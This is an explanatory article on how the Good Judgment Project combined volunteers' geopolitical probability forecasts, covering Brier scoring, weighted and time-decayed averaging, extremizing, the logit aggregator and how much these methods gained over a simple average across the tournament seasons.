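# How the Good Judgment Project combined its forecasts: weighted averaging and extremizing

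## The first tournament season and its algorithm, 2011–2012

The Good Judgment Project was a research team, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, that gathered probability forecasts of world events from thousands of volunteers between 2011 and 2015. For each event, an algorithm combined the volunteers' probabilities into one forecast. The team was one of five university-based groups competing in a series of tournaments run by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research arm of the US intelligence agencies. Questions ranged from elections and international negotiations to pandemics. An early one, from September 2011, was who would take office as president of Russia the following year. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) puts the four-year total at more than a million forecasts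 on over 500 events. IARPA (2017) has since made the data public.

Combining forecasts was part of the project's assignment from the start. When IARPA called for proposals in June 2010, it noted that no research had yet optimized an aggregation method using information about large numbers of forecasters, according to Route Fifty's *Spymasters in search of forecasting software to enhance intell analysis* (2010). IARPA's program page, *Aggregative Contingent Estimation*, lists past performance, expertise and cognitive style among the factors a combining formula might use. The first season ran from September 2011 to April 2012 and produced the project's first published algorithm.

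### Scores, odds and calibration

IARPA measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of the squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened (1 for the outcome that occurred, 0 for any other). A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 2. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a forecaster who puts 90% on an event. If it happens, the score is (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02. If it does not, the score is 1.62. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.5 on every yes-or-no question. Because the differences are squared, confident errors raise the score far more than cautious ones, and forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe.

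Questions stayed open for about three months on average, and forecasters could revise their forecasts at any time, so the score had to cover the whole period. The project computed a Brier score for each day a question was open, averaged those scores for each question, and then averaged across questions. A question that closed within a week counted as much as one that ran for a year. On a long question, becoming accurate only in the last few days improved the combined forecast's score very little.

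The obvious way to combine forecasts is the simple average, which is the unweighted mean of every forecaster's latest probability. It is also the baseline against which every other method is compared. If five people give 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the simple average is 0.74.

Some of the methods are easier to follow in odds. The odds of a probability p are p/(1 − p), so 0.74 corresponds to odds of 0.74/0.26, or about 2.85 to 1. The log-odds, or logit, is the natural logarithm of the odds, which is about 1.05 for 0.74, 0 for 0.5, and −1.05 for 0.26. This scale stretches out the ends of the probability range. Going from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the odds by 11, and so does going from 0.5 to about 0.92, so the two moves are equal in log-odds even though the first is a much smaller change in probability.

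Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives 70% to each of a hundred events and about 70 of them happen, the forecaster is well calibrated at that level. If 85 happen, the forecasts were underconfident, meaning too close to 50%.

### What was known in 2011

By 2011 statisticians and psychologists had spent decades trying to improve on the simple average, with little success. Clemen (1989) reviewed more than 200 works in *Combining forecasts* and reported that in many studies the simple average had "performed best or almost best". In one competition on 1,001 economic time series, the organizers tried two ways of combining the competing methods. Both did well against the individual methods, and the simple average was the better of the two. More refined schemes, which set the weights by estimating how the forecasts' errors were correlated,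 performed poorly. Some researchers suspected that the estimated weights were too unstable to be useful, but Clemen listed the success of the simple average as still needing an explanation.

For probabilities of yes-or-no events, Winkler and Poses (1993) also found that simple averages seemed to work "as well as or better than fancier combining methods", as quoted by Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017) in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*. In *The effects of averaging subjective probability estimates between and within judges*, Ariely, Au and colleagues (2000) found substantial improvement from averaging the estimates of as few as two to six people.

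Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved in *Combining probability forecasts* that a weighted average of calibrated forecasts is itself uncalibrated if it gives weight to at least two distinct ones. Such an average also lacks sharpness, meaning that its probabilities stay too far from 0 and 1.

As an extreme example, suppose that half of all events in some class happen. One forecaster knows nothing about them and always answers 0.5, while another always knows the outcome and answers 0 or 1. Both are perfectly calibrated. Their equal-weight average is 0.75 for every event that will happen and 0.25 for every event that will not, so events given a 75% chance always happen. Giving the better-informed forecaster more weight helps, but the average for events that will happen stays below 1 as long as the other forecaster has any weight. Ranjan and Gneiting corrected this by averaging the forecasts and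 then passing the result through a curve that recalibrates it.

The theorem is consistent with the older evidence. Clemen's review was about the choice of weights, and much of it dealt with quantities such as national output or sales, where averaging has no built-in tendency to produce overly cautious forecasts. The theorem applies only to probabilities, but it shows that stopping at the average is a mistake whatever the weights. Together, they suggested that a team in IARPA's tournament would gain little from sophisticated weighting and perhaps a good deal from adjusting the average afterward.

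Curves for doing so already existed. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity*, trace the one the project adopted to Karmarkar (1978) and to Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*. The 1994 paper is about how random error in people's judgments can make the same people look overconfident in one analysis and underconfident in another. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar also credit Ariely and colleagues with pointing out the benefits of such an adjustment. Nobody had tried it on thousands of forecasters and real political events.

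### The algorithm, step by step

*The Good Judgment Project* (Ungar, Mellers and colleagues, 2012) describes the first season's method, which weighted each forecaster, weighted each forecast by its age, and then transformed the result.

Before the season began, volunteers took about two hours of psychological and political tests. These included Raven's matrices (a test of abstract reasoning), a numeracy test, a test of political knowledge, and the cognitive reflection test, whose problems each have a tempting wrong answer. People who did well on the tests tended to forecast better, so the algorithm gave more weight to forecasters with higher scores and more expertise.

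**Discounting old forecasts.** Most events become easier to predict as their date approaches, and a volunteer who answered in the first week and never came back leaves an outdated forecast in the pool. On many days too few people made forecasts to rely on that day's alone, so Ungar and colleagues let the weight of each forecast decay exponentially with its age. In most of their tests, the best time constant, the time in which a weight falls to about 37% of its starting value, was a couple of days. With a time constant of two days, a forecast from today has a weight of 1, one from four days ago 0.14, and one from a week ago 0.03. If one person forecast 0.6 four days ago and another forecasts 0.9 today, the simple average is 0.75 and the weighted average is 0.86.

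These weights produce a weighted mean, p, which still lies somewhere between the lowest and the highest individual forecast.

**Transforming the mean.** The last step pushes p away from 0.5:

transformed forecast = p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a)

This step was later called extremizing, and a is the extremizing parameter. When a is 1, the forecast doesn't change. Larger values push the forecast further toward 0 or 1, whichever is nearer, but a forecast of exactly 0.5 stays the same. The formula raises the odds to the power a, which is the same as multiplying the log-odds by a. Ungar and colleagues used values of a between 3 and 4. Their reason was that people who know little about a question give forecasts close to 0.5, which pulls the mean toward 0.5.

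With equal weights, the five forecasts from before have a mean of 0.74, or odds of 2.846. Cubing the odds (a = 3) gives 23.06, which converts back to a probability of 23.06/24.06, or about 0.96. With a = 4 the result would be about 0.985. Both results are above 0.9, the highest of the five forecasts, so no weighted average of those forecasts could have produced them.

### When the transformation pays

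Moving a forecast from 0.74 to 0.96 improves its Brier score from 0.135 to 0.003 if the event occurs, but worsens it from 1.10 to 1.84 if the event does not. The possible loss is between five and six times the possible gain, so such forecasts must be right more than five times as often as they are wrong for the change to improve the average score.

The exact threshold follows from the score itself. Suppose that events of this kind, the ones for which the mean comes out at 0.74, happen with frequency f. The expected Brier score of a forecast q is then

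2(q − f)² + 2f(1 − f)

The second term is the same for every forecast, so the forecast q that lies nearer to f does better in the long run. The midpoint of 0.74 and 0.96 is 0.85, so the transformation improves the long-run score if such events happen more than about 85% of the time.

| Combined forecast | Event happens | Event does not happen | Expected score if 74% of such events happen | Expected score if 90% happen |
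|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average, 0.74 | 0.135 | 1.10 | 0.385 | 0.231 |
| Transformed with a = 3, 0.96 | 0.003 | 1.84 | 0.480 | 0.187 |

If the average were already calibrated, extremizing it this hard would make the forecasts much worse, as the third column of scores shows. The method assumes that the crowd's average is badly underconfident, so that an event the crowd puts at 74% is usually close to certain. Only data could show whether that was true of political forecasts.

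### The first season's experiment

The data came from an experiment inside the tournament. Mellers and colleagues counted 2,246 participants at the outset, and 85 questions closed in time to be scored. Volunteers needed at least a bachelor's degree. They received $150 for meeting a minimum level of participation, regardless of accuracy, and competed for places on a public leaderboard.

The project randomly assigned forecasters to one of twelve conditions, which combined three training options with four ways of working. Forecasters received no training, a module of about 45 minutes on probability, or a module of similar length on thinking through scenarios. The probability module taught them to look for comparable past cases, average several estimates, and beware of overconfidence. Some people forecast alone, while others worked alone but could see the distribution of other people's forecasts.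 A third group traded in a prediction market, where the price of a contract serves as the forecast. The rest joined team polls, in which members debated the questions online and explained their reasoning, but each gave their own probability.

Both kinds of training improved accuracy, and so did seeing other people's forecasts. Team members did better than people who worked alone, whether or not those people could see the crowd's forecasts. Ungar and colleagues then combined the forecasts from the three conditions without a market, using the unweighted mean alone, with each of the three steps added separately, and with all three at once.

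The transformation helped most, followed by the decay of old forecasts and then the weights from test scores. The team polls with all three steps applied had the lowest errors. These results are roughly what one would expect from the older literature and Ranjan and Gneiting's theorem together. The tests did identify better forecasters, but giving those people more weight barely changed the combined forecast. Ungar and colleagues welcomed this, since few organizations have intelligence and personality scores for their forecasters. Asking people to rate their own expertise also helped only marginally. Forecasters had some idea of when they were ignorant, but they were poor at judging how ignorant they were compared with everyone else.

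Each formula combined the same forecasts of the same questions, so the ranking cannot come from differences between forecasters. But Ungar and colleagues do not describe testing the formulas on questions they had held back when choosing the weights, the time constant and the value of a. With 85 questions, some of the gain could come from tuning the formula to one season's events. They report that the results were not very sensitive to the exact settings, which makes the order of the three steps more believable than the precise value of any parameter.

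### Averaging first, and the median

Averaging the forecasts and then transforming the result worked better than transforming each person's forecast before averaging. The second method has a respectable theory behind it, which treats each forecast as the truth plus random noise on the log-odds scale. It worked poorly in practice, partly because volunteers sometimes answered 0% or 100%, and the log-odds of those answers are infinite.

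Even without such answers, the two orders give different results. If half the forecasters say 0.9 and the other half, who know nothing, say 0.5, averaging first gives 0.7, which a = 3 turns into 0.93. Transforming first turns each 0.9 into 0.999 but leaves each 0.5 unchanged, so the average is only 0.75.

Ungar and colleagues found that the median, the only serious rival to the transformed mean, came a close second. It also needs no parameter. The median works because errors around a high probability are lopsided. A forecast for a 90% event can be far too low but at most ten points too high. If five people forecast 0.5, 0.85, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.95, the 0.5 pulls the mean down to 0.82, while the median stays at 0.9. However, the median cannot go beyond the middle forecast, and it is sometimes less extreme than the mean. For the five forecasts that average 0.74, the median is 0.7.

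Ungar and colleagues did not think a setting of 3 to 4 was right for every question. They observed that if all the forecasters give the same number, one could argue for leaving it alone. The formula, however, turns an average of 0.74 into 0.96 whether the forecasters all agree or their forecasts are scattered. When the paper appeared, they were still working on how much to transform forecasts for different problems.

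## The two papers of 2014: why averages are too cautious, and the log-odds model

The first season's algorithm worked, but it left open why the crowd's average was so underconfident and how to choose the parameter *a* other than by tuning. Project members addressed both problems in 2014. Baron, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, traced the underconfidence to random error in people's judgments and to differences in the evidence forecasters had. Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, modeled how experts arrive at their probabilities and used the model to derive a formula for combining them.

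### Random error on a bounded scale

Probabilities stop at 0 and 1, so errors that are equally common in both directions do not cancel in the mean. Suppose two people have evidence that justifies a forecast of 0.9, which is 2.20 in log-odds. One errs upward by 1.5 in log-odds and answers 0.976, and the other errs downward by the same amount and answers 0.668. The mean of their answers is 0.82. Averaging their log-odds instead cancels the errors and gives 0.9.

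The median also escapes this distortion. If we add a third person who makes no error and answers 0.9, the median of the three forecasts is 0.9, while the mean is 0.85. Converting log-odds to probabilities preserves the order of the forecasts, so the middle one stays in the middle. Baron and colleagues say only that the mean of the log-odds "arguably" escapes the distortion. It does if the errors are symmetric on the log-odds scale.

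Extremizing can correct the mean only roughly, because the value of a needed to recover the right answer depends on what that answer is. With errors of 1.5 in each direction, a must be about 1.66 when the right answer is 0.6, 1.44 when it is 0.9, and 1.22 when it is 0.99.

### Evidence that forecasters do not share

Now suppose nobody makes errors. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) gives the example of a coin whose probability of heads is unknown, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Two people have to forecast tomorrow's flip. Each sees one practice flip, which lands heads, so both correctly forecast a 2/3 chance of heads.

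If they watched the same flip, 2/3 is also the right combined forecast. But if they watched different flips, they have seen two heads between them, which justifies 3/4. The mean, the median and the mean log-odds all give 2/3 in either case, because any average of two identical numbers is that number. Each person sensibly stayed close to 1/2 because they knew so little, and averaging leaves the combined forecast just as close to 1/2, even when the two people together know more than either does alone.

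| Method | Same evidence, random errors (0.668, 0.9, 0.976) | Different evidence, no errors (2/3, 2/3) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Median | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| Mean of the log-odds | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| What all the evidence justifies | 0.90 | 0.75 |

How far to extremize depends on how the pieces of evidence are related. If they are independent given the outcome, and everyone started from 1/2, the right method is to add the log-odds, which for two people means a = 2. Two forecasts of 2/3 would then combine to 0.8. In the coin-flip example, the combined forecast should be only 0.75, or an a of about 1.58, because the two flips are evidence about the same hidden bias and partly repeat each other. Later models of information overlap are meant to estimate this repetition.

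The starting probability also matters. *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2026) points out that summing log-odds without first subtracting the shared starting probability counts that probability twice. The online essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example in which two experts both start at 10%, and independent evidence moves each of them to 25%. Each expert's evidence triples the odds, so together they should raise the odds ninefold, from 1:9 to 1:1, for a combined forecast of 50%. Extremizing away from 0.5 with a = 2 would instead lower the forecast from 25% to 10%. The project's formula is therefore safest on questions where an uninformed person would start near 0.5.

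In principle, the median can separate the two causes, because random error does not distort it but unshared evidence does. The value of a that best corrects the median should therefore reflect unshared evidence alone, and any increase in a needed to correct the mean should reflect random error. Imagine three people whose own evidence justifies 0.8, while all their evidence together justifies 0.94. With errors of −1.5, 0 and +1.5 in log-odds, they answer 0.47, 0.80 and 0.95. The median, 0.80, needs an a of 2 to reach 0.94, while the mean, 0.74, needs about 2.7. Baron and colleagues found that one transformation approximately removes both distortions, with different parameters for the mean and the median.

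### Overconfident people, underconfident crowd

Extremizing looks odd because the project found that its individual forecasters were overconfident. Mellers and colleagues found that in the first two seasons, the share of correct forecasts was lower than the stated confidence at every level of confidence. Forecasts of 100% made in the first fifth of the time a question was open were right only about 70% of the time.

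In *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) compared forecasters' confidence with their accuracy across three seasons and nearly half a million forecasts. Forecasters were slightly overconfident. On average, they were 65.4% sure that they had picked the right outcome, and they were right 63.3% of the time.

Yet in *Probability Aggregation in Time-Series* (2014), Satopää, Jensen and colleagues sorted more than 2,300 of the project's forecasters into five groups by self-rated expertise and found all five underconfident. Moore and colleagues had compared people's confidence with how often those same people were right, whereas Satopää, Jensen and colleagues compared each group's log-odds with an estimate of what the whole crowd's forecasts justified.

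A small change to the coin example shows how both findings can hold. If each person exaggerates a little, saying 0.7 after a head and 0.3 after a tail, they are individually overconfident, because the side they favor comes up only 67% of the time. But when two people have watched different flips and both say 0.7, heads comes up 75% of the time, so their average of 0.7 is too low.

Random error also makes individuals look overconfident, because their most extreme forecasts tend to be ones that error has pushed too far toward 0 or 1. But in an average of many people's forecasts, the same kind of error pulls the result toward 0.5.

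The project could therefore warn its forecasters against overconfidence and extremize their average without contradicting itself. Moore and colleagues found that training cut overconfidence from 4.3 to 2.0 percentage points among people who worked alone. The training improves the forecasts that go into the average, but it doesn't give each forecaster the others' evidence.

### Deriving the logit aggregator

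Satopää, Baron and colleagues turned this into a statistical model. Let L be the log-odds of the probability that the experts should be giving. Expert i reports log-odds of

yᵢ = L/a + eᵢ

Here eᵢ is random error, normally distributed with mean 0 and the same variance for every expert. The number a is a bias that all the experts share. If a is 2, everyone reports half the log-odds they should, apart from random error. When the right forecast is 0.95, their forecasts would center on about 0.81.

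The next step is to find the L that makes the observed forecasts most likely. With normal errors, this L minimizes the sum of the squared differences between yᵢ and L/a. That sum is smallest when L/a equals the mean of the reported log-odds, so the estimate of L is that mean multiplied by a, regardless of the variance of the errors.

Turning log-odds back into odds changes the mean into a geometric mean, which for N numbers is the Nth root of their product. If G is the geometric mean of the experts' odds, then

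combined forecast = G^a / (1 + G^a)

The logit aggregator takes the geometric mean of the forecasts' odds, raises it to the power a, and converts the result back to a probability. For the five forecasts 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the odds are 1.5, 2.33, 2.33, 4 and 9. Their product is 294 and its fifth root is 3.12, so with a = 1 the combined forecast is 0.757, a little above the simple average of 0.74. With a = 2 the odds become 9.71 and the forecast is about 0.907.

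The last step is the same transformation that the project used in its first season, applied to a different average. The order of transforming and averaging no longer matters, because multiplying every log-odds by a and then averaging gives the same result as averaging first. Weights are also easy to add, and *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) gives a version in which each forecaster's log-odds has its own weight.

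The formula extremizes only because the shared bias in the model is multiplicative. *Extremizing with the logistic model*, a note that derives a similar estimator, points out that an additive bias does not lead to the same kind of result. If everyone's log-odds were too low by a fixed amount, the correction would raise every forecast, including those below 0.5.

### Choosing a, and forecasts of 0 and 1

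Estimating a requires the outcomes of more than one question, as well as the forecasts. The forecasts alone are not enough because a crowd centered on 0.81 might be unbiased about an event with a probability of 0.81, or too cautious about one with a probability of 0.95. One question is not enough because, if the crowd is on the correct side of 0.5, raising a always improves the score, so the best-fitting value is infinite.

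Satopää, Jensen and colleagues fitted their version of the aggregator on one set of questions, choosing the bias terms that gave the smallest squared error between combined forecasts and outcomes. They then applied those values to questions they had held back.

Satopää, Jensen and colleagues also had to deal with answers of exactly 0 or 1, which had caused problems for Ungar and colleagues. Each of the 166 questions in the data had received at least one of each. Satopää, Jensen and colleagues changed the 0s to 0.01 and the 1s to 0.99. Ariely and colleagues had suggested 0.02 and 0.98, but Satopää, Jensen and colleagues reported that any reasonable choice gave similar results.

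The choice of cutoff matters more in a small group. If the person who said 0.9 in the five-forecast example says 1 instead, the aggregator at a = 1 gives 0.81 when that answer is counted as 0.98, 0.83 when it is counted as 0.99, and 0.89 when it is counted as 0.999. The simple average would be 0.76. One extreme forecast can move an average of log-odds much further than an average of probabilities, and the cutoff limits how far.

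### The test on 69 events

Satopää, Baron and colleagues tested the aggregator on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 of the project's experts, and it beat several widely used methods. *Aggregating forecasts*, an online review of the paper, reports that the aggregator had better Brier scores than methods including the mean, the median, the logarithmic opinion pool and the beta-transformed linear opinion pool.

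The log-odds model beat the logarithmic pool, which in its usual form, with weights that add up to 1, averages log-odds without extremizing. This suggests that averaging log-odds was not enough on its own. The model also beat Ranjan and Gneiting's beta-transformed pool, which recalibrates an average of probabilities, and that result is evidence for averaging log-odds instead.

According to the same review, the values of a that minimized the Brier score ranged from 1.161 to 3.921. All are above 1, so some extremizing helped in every case, but the range is wide. For the five forecasts above, the lowest value gives a probability of 0.79 (odds of about 4 to 1) and the highest gives 0.99 (about 86 to 1). Neyman cites the paper as finding that a = 2 performs well. That is lower than the first season's 3 to 4, as one would expect if averaging log-odds has already removed the effect of random error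 and left only unshared evidence to correct for. A later critic charged that the researchers had chosen the value of a with hindsight.

The review also reports that the experts' real forecasts did not follow the distribution that the model assumes. The derivation therefore cannot guarantee that the formula is the best for these data, so the evidence for it is how well it scored. Having only one parameter helps, because it makes the formula less likely to fit chance patterns in the 69 events.

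The larger test by Satopää, Jensen and colleagues suggests that extremizing improved accuracy more than the choice of scale did. They scored three methods on held-back questions from the first two seasons, using versions that updated each day and allowed for self-rated expertise. On the tournament's scoring range of 0 to 2, where lower is better, the weighted mean scored 0.204, the beta-transformed mean 0.182 and the logit aggregator 0.180. Only the last two could extremize. Satopää, Jensen and colleagues judged both of them overconfident, which suggests they extremized too far, and a fuller model of how the crowd's belief changes over time did better, at 0.164.

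### More than two outcomes and the additivity objection

Some tournament questions had three or more possible answers. For these, Satopää, Jensen and colleagues describe an extension that picks one outcome as a base case and works with the log-odds of every other outcome relative to it, which ensures that the probabilities add up to 1. Without extremizing, this is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the forecasts for each outcome and rescaling. In an example from Neyman, one expert gives sun, cloud and rain probabilities of 60%, 36% and 4%, and another gives them 75%, 5% and 20%. The combined forecast is 75%, 15% and 10%. Extremizing raises each of these to the power a and rescales again, which with a = 2 gives about 95%, 4% and 2%.

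Applying the yes-or-no formula to each outcome separately can produce probabilities that don't add up to 100%, and *Average probabilities, not log odds* rejects averaging log-odds for this reason. In its example, exactly one of A, B and C must happen. Three experts each give 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the other two. The simple average gives each event a third, but the geometric mean of the odds gives each 32.5%, for a total of 97.5%. Extremizing the geometric mean with a = 2 makes the problem far worse, lowering each event to about 19% and the total to 56%.

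The several-outcome version does make the probabilities add up to 100%. By symmetry, it gives each event a third, whatever the value of a. In the discussion below the essay, though, its author replies that the forecast for A now depends on which other questions the experts have answered. It is 32.5% if they are asked only about A, and 33.3% if they are also asked about B and C. The gap is much larger in the weather example, where the chance of sun is 75% when cloud and rain are separate answers, but 68% when the only choices are sun and no sun. The simple average is 67.5% either way.

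Sometimes the extra answers should change the forecast. Neyman imagines a monster hiding under one of three beds. One expert has looked under the first bed and another under the second, and neither saw it. Both put the chance that it is under the third at just under 50%, so the simple average is also just under 50%. The several-outcome logarithmic pool gives the third bed about 95%, because each expert's near-zero probability for the bed they checked sharply lowers the pooled probability for that bed. Asking the experts only about the third bed would have lost that information.

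But this does not fully answer the objection. At a = 1, splitting up the alternatives to an outcome can never lower that outcome's probability, whereas real evidence sometimes would. The essay also describes a case where the simple average is exactly right, because one expert has taken all the available information into account, the others add nothing, and nobody can tell which expert is which. The logit model instead assumes that every expert reports the same underlying probability, but noisily and too cautiously.

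The additivity problem was minor for the tournament. IARPA fixed the possible answers to each question in advance, and according to Moore and colleagues, 227 of the 344 questions in the first three seasons had only two. The problem would matter more to someone who needs consistent probabilities across many related events.

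## How much accuracy the algorithms added over a simple average

*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017) compares the project's algorithm with a prediction market over the second and third seasons, when more than 2,400 people forecast 261 events. The project randomly assigned them to trade in the market or to state probabilities in polls, alone or in teams. In both seasons, market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the polls. But the team polls were more accurate than the market when the project discounted old forecasts, weighted forecasters by past performance and recalibrated the result. Pavel Atanasov, a decision psychologist on the project, wrote in Scientific American's *The Best Bet in Crowd Prediction* that the polls had 10 to 20% less error than the market.

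The algorithm was not the only reason for that lead. Team members could discuss the questions, while the traders worked alone. The market was also poorly designed for a crowd of this size. It was a continuous double auction, in which a trade needs a buyer and a seller who agree on a price, and it worked poorly on questions that attracted few traders. In *Crowd Prediction Systems*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024) compared the auction with a second market that the project ran in the third season, where an automated market maker always quoted a price. The second market had a Brier score of 0.211, against 0.245 for the auction.

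*Research Summary: Prediction Polling*, an online review of the project's papers, directly compares the algorithm with the simple average. It reports a 35% gain from the algorithm in the early seasons, compared with about 10% each from training and teamwork. The fourth season is a stricter test because the project set the algorithm's parameters before the season began.

### The final algorithm

At the start of each season, the project fitted the algorithm to data from all previous seasons. It first chose how many old forecasts to drop, then set the forecasters' weights, and then chose *a*. The fitting method, elastic net regularization, penalizes large parameter values, which makes the algorithm less likely to fit chance patterns.

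By the fourth season, the algorithm dropped older forecasts entirely instead of gradually reducing their weight, as it had in the first season. It kept the most recent 20% of forecasts on a question from regular teams and the most recent 73% from superforecasters, the top 2% of each season's forecasters. One likely reason is that superforecasters revised their forecasts more often, so fewer of their forecasts were out of date.

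The weights now depended mainly on past accuracy, which the project could not have used in its first season. In regular teams the most accurate forecaster had about 16 times the weight of the median one, and among superforecasters about 13 times. If one person with a weight of 16 says 0.9 and 16 people with a weight of 1 each say 0.6, the simple average is 0.62 and the weighted average is 0.75. Forecasters also got more weight for revising often, spending more time on the site, and scoring well on tests of intelligence and political knowledge, but Atanasov and colleagues describe these factors as secondary. According to Scientific American, a record of about twenty questions was enough to make past accuracy useful.

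The extremizing parameter, *a*, was 1.5 for regular teams and 1.32 for superforecasters, far below the 3 to 4 used in the first season. A weighted mean of 0.74 becomes 0.96 with *a* = 3, but only 0.83 with *a* = 1.5 and 0.80 with *a* = 1.32. Since the project chose *a* last, the earlier steps had already removed many of the outdated and poorly informed forecasts that pull an average toward 0.5.

### Scores from the fourth season

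Atanasov and colleagues scored the polls on 136 questions. They also scored two markets that used automated market makers, one for regular forecasters and one for superforecasters.

| Forecasters | Simple average of team polls | Full algorithm | Reduction in Brier score | Separate market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 0.228 | 0.203 | 11% | 0.215 |
| Superforecasters | 0.166 | 0.156 | 6% | 0.173 |

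As in the earlier experiment, the market was more accurate than the simple average for regular forecasters, and the algorithm was more accurate than the market. For superforecasters, even the simple average was more accurate than the market. The polls' lead over the markets was small enough to be due to chance, even with the full algorithm.

Choosing better forecasters helped more than using a better formula. The superforecasters' simple average beat the full algorithm applied to the regular teams. The April 2024 preprint gives the margin as 15%, but its scores of 0.166 and 0.203 imply 18%. The simple average of just two superforecaster teams, with 24 to 28 people in total, also beat the full algorithm applied to 430 regular forecasters, for all ten pairs of teams that Atanasov and colleagues tried.

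Going from the regular teams' simple average to the superforecasters' full algorithm lowers the score by 0.072. If we switch to superforecasters first, the algorithm accounts for 0.010 of that, or 14%. If we apply the algorithm first, it accounts for 0.025, or 35%. The order matters because the algorithm and the selection of superforecasters overlap, as both give more influence to people with good records. The superforecasters also worked with one another, so their advantage includes any benefit of having better teammates.

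The 11% gain in the fourth season is much smaller than the 35% reported for the early seasons. Some of the difference may be because the fourth-season forecasters worked in teams and had already shared some of what they knew. An algorithm has more room to improve on the average of people who work alone. The fourth-season figure is the better guide to how much a similar algorithm would help an organization's teams, because it doesn't depend on settings chosen after the results were known.

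Averaging log-odds instead of probabilities made almost no difference at this stage. The superforecasters' polls scored 0.157 with the weighted logit aggregator and 0.156 with the weighted mean. Each version had its own fitted parameters, which could offset much of the difference between the two scales.

Further recalibration of the polls could have added little accuracy. Atanasov and colleagues split the Brier score into calibration error and discrimination, which is how well the forecasts separated events that happened from those that didn't. After the full algorithm, calibration error was only 0.008 for regular teams and 0.009 for superforecasters. The superforecasters' whole advantage over regular teams was in discrimination. Extremizing cannot improve discrimination, because it moves every forecast along the same curve and leaves their ranking unchanged.

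### Was the extremizing parameter chosen with hindsight?

Once the outcomes are known, some value of *a* other than 1 will usually improve the score of a miscalibrated set of forecasts. One critic argued that the published gains from extremizing came partly from choosing *a* in hindsight and might not carry over to new questions. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* cites an unnamed expert who thought the success of extremizing in the tournament was a fluke. On this view, extremizing would improve scores slightly most of the time but occasionally make them much worse.

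The fourth season's poll scores are a partial answer, since all the parameters came from earlier seasons. But those scores reflect the combined effect of extremizing and the other two steps. The superforecasters' market allows a cleaner test because its prices had not gone through any algorithm, so Atanasov and colleagues could apply extremizing alone.

| Source of the parameter | a | Mean Brier score | Standard deviation across questions |
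|---|---|---|---|
| None, raw market price | 1.00 | 0.173 | 0.242 |
| Earlier seasons | 1.32 | 0.161 | 0.273 |
| Best value for the fourth season, in hindsight | 1.75 | 0.158 | 0.301 |

The project already used the extremizing value of 1.32 for superforecasters' polls, and the same value would have worked best for the third season's market. It lowered the fourth-season score by 7%. The best value in hindsight would have lowered it by 9%, so about four-fifths of the possible gain was available without knowing the outcomes. This is good evidence that extremizing helps even when the value is chosen in advance, at least from one season to the next.

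The expert was right about the pattern of gains and losses. The standard deviation rose with *a* because confident errors are penalized so heavily. But the mean score includes those losses, and it still improved. Someone might still reasonably prefer the raw price if a single confident mistake would be disastrous for them.

The test is limited as evidence about polls because a market price isn't an average of stated probabilities. This market's design could also make its prices too cautious. The market maker's liquidity setting determined how far each purchase moved the price, and buying 100 shares at an opening price of $50 raised it only to $59.87. If traders stopped before the price reached the probability they believed, extremizing would correct for the market's design as well as for evidence that the traders didn't have in common.

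### Recalibrating before or after averaging

Researchers on another IARPA-funded project, the Aggregative Contingent Estimation System, achieved larger gains with forecasts from their own 1,401 volunteers. They tested different ways of recalibrating and averaging forecasts on 176 yes-or-no questions. They fitted each method to 90% of the questions, scored it on the other 10%, and repeated this until every question had a score.

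| Method | Reduction in Brier score compared with the simple average |
|---|---|
| Recalibrate each forecast, then average the probabilities | 19.7% |
| Average the probabilities, then recalibrate | 21.9% |
| Recalibrate each forecast, then average the log-odds | 26.7% |
| The same, with a separate curve for each forecaster | 28.2% |

On the probability scale, recalibrating after averaging worked slightly better than recalibrating before it. Ranjan and Gneiting's theorem would suggest this result, since averaging recalibrated forecasts introduces a new error that no later step removes.

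The best methods recalibrated forecasts before averaging them, but the improvement from 21.9% to 26.7% comes from averaging log-odds instead of probabilities. Recalibration in this study multiplies each forecast's log-odds by one number and adds another. If those two numbers are the same for everyone, recalibrating before or after averaging the log-odds gives the same result, as with the logit aggregator.

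When each forecaster has a separate correction curve, the corrections have to come before the averaging. Separate curves raised the gain to 28.2% because of a few large improvements, but they gave worse forecasts than the shared curve on 131 of the 176 questions. The differences between the methods are also uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the gain from averaging the probabilities first is 8.8% to 35.4%.

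Extremizing was probably a minor part of the 26.7%. The fitted curve multiplied the log-odds by only about 1.16, a mild value of *a*. It also cut the odds roughly in half, turning a combined forecast of 50% into 33%, a shift that the Good Judgment Project's formula does not make. The questions all asked whether something would happen by a deadline, and mostly it did not, so the volunteers had overestimated the chance of change.

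### Bias, information and noise

*Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, by Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, examines how each method improved accuracy. It attributes error to bias, noise and a lack of information. Bias is a systematic tendency to forecast too high or too low. Noise is variation in the forecasts that is unrelated to the outcomes. The more information forecasters have, the more closely their forecasts follow the outcomes.

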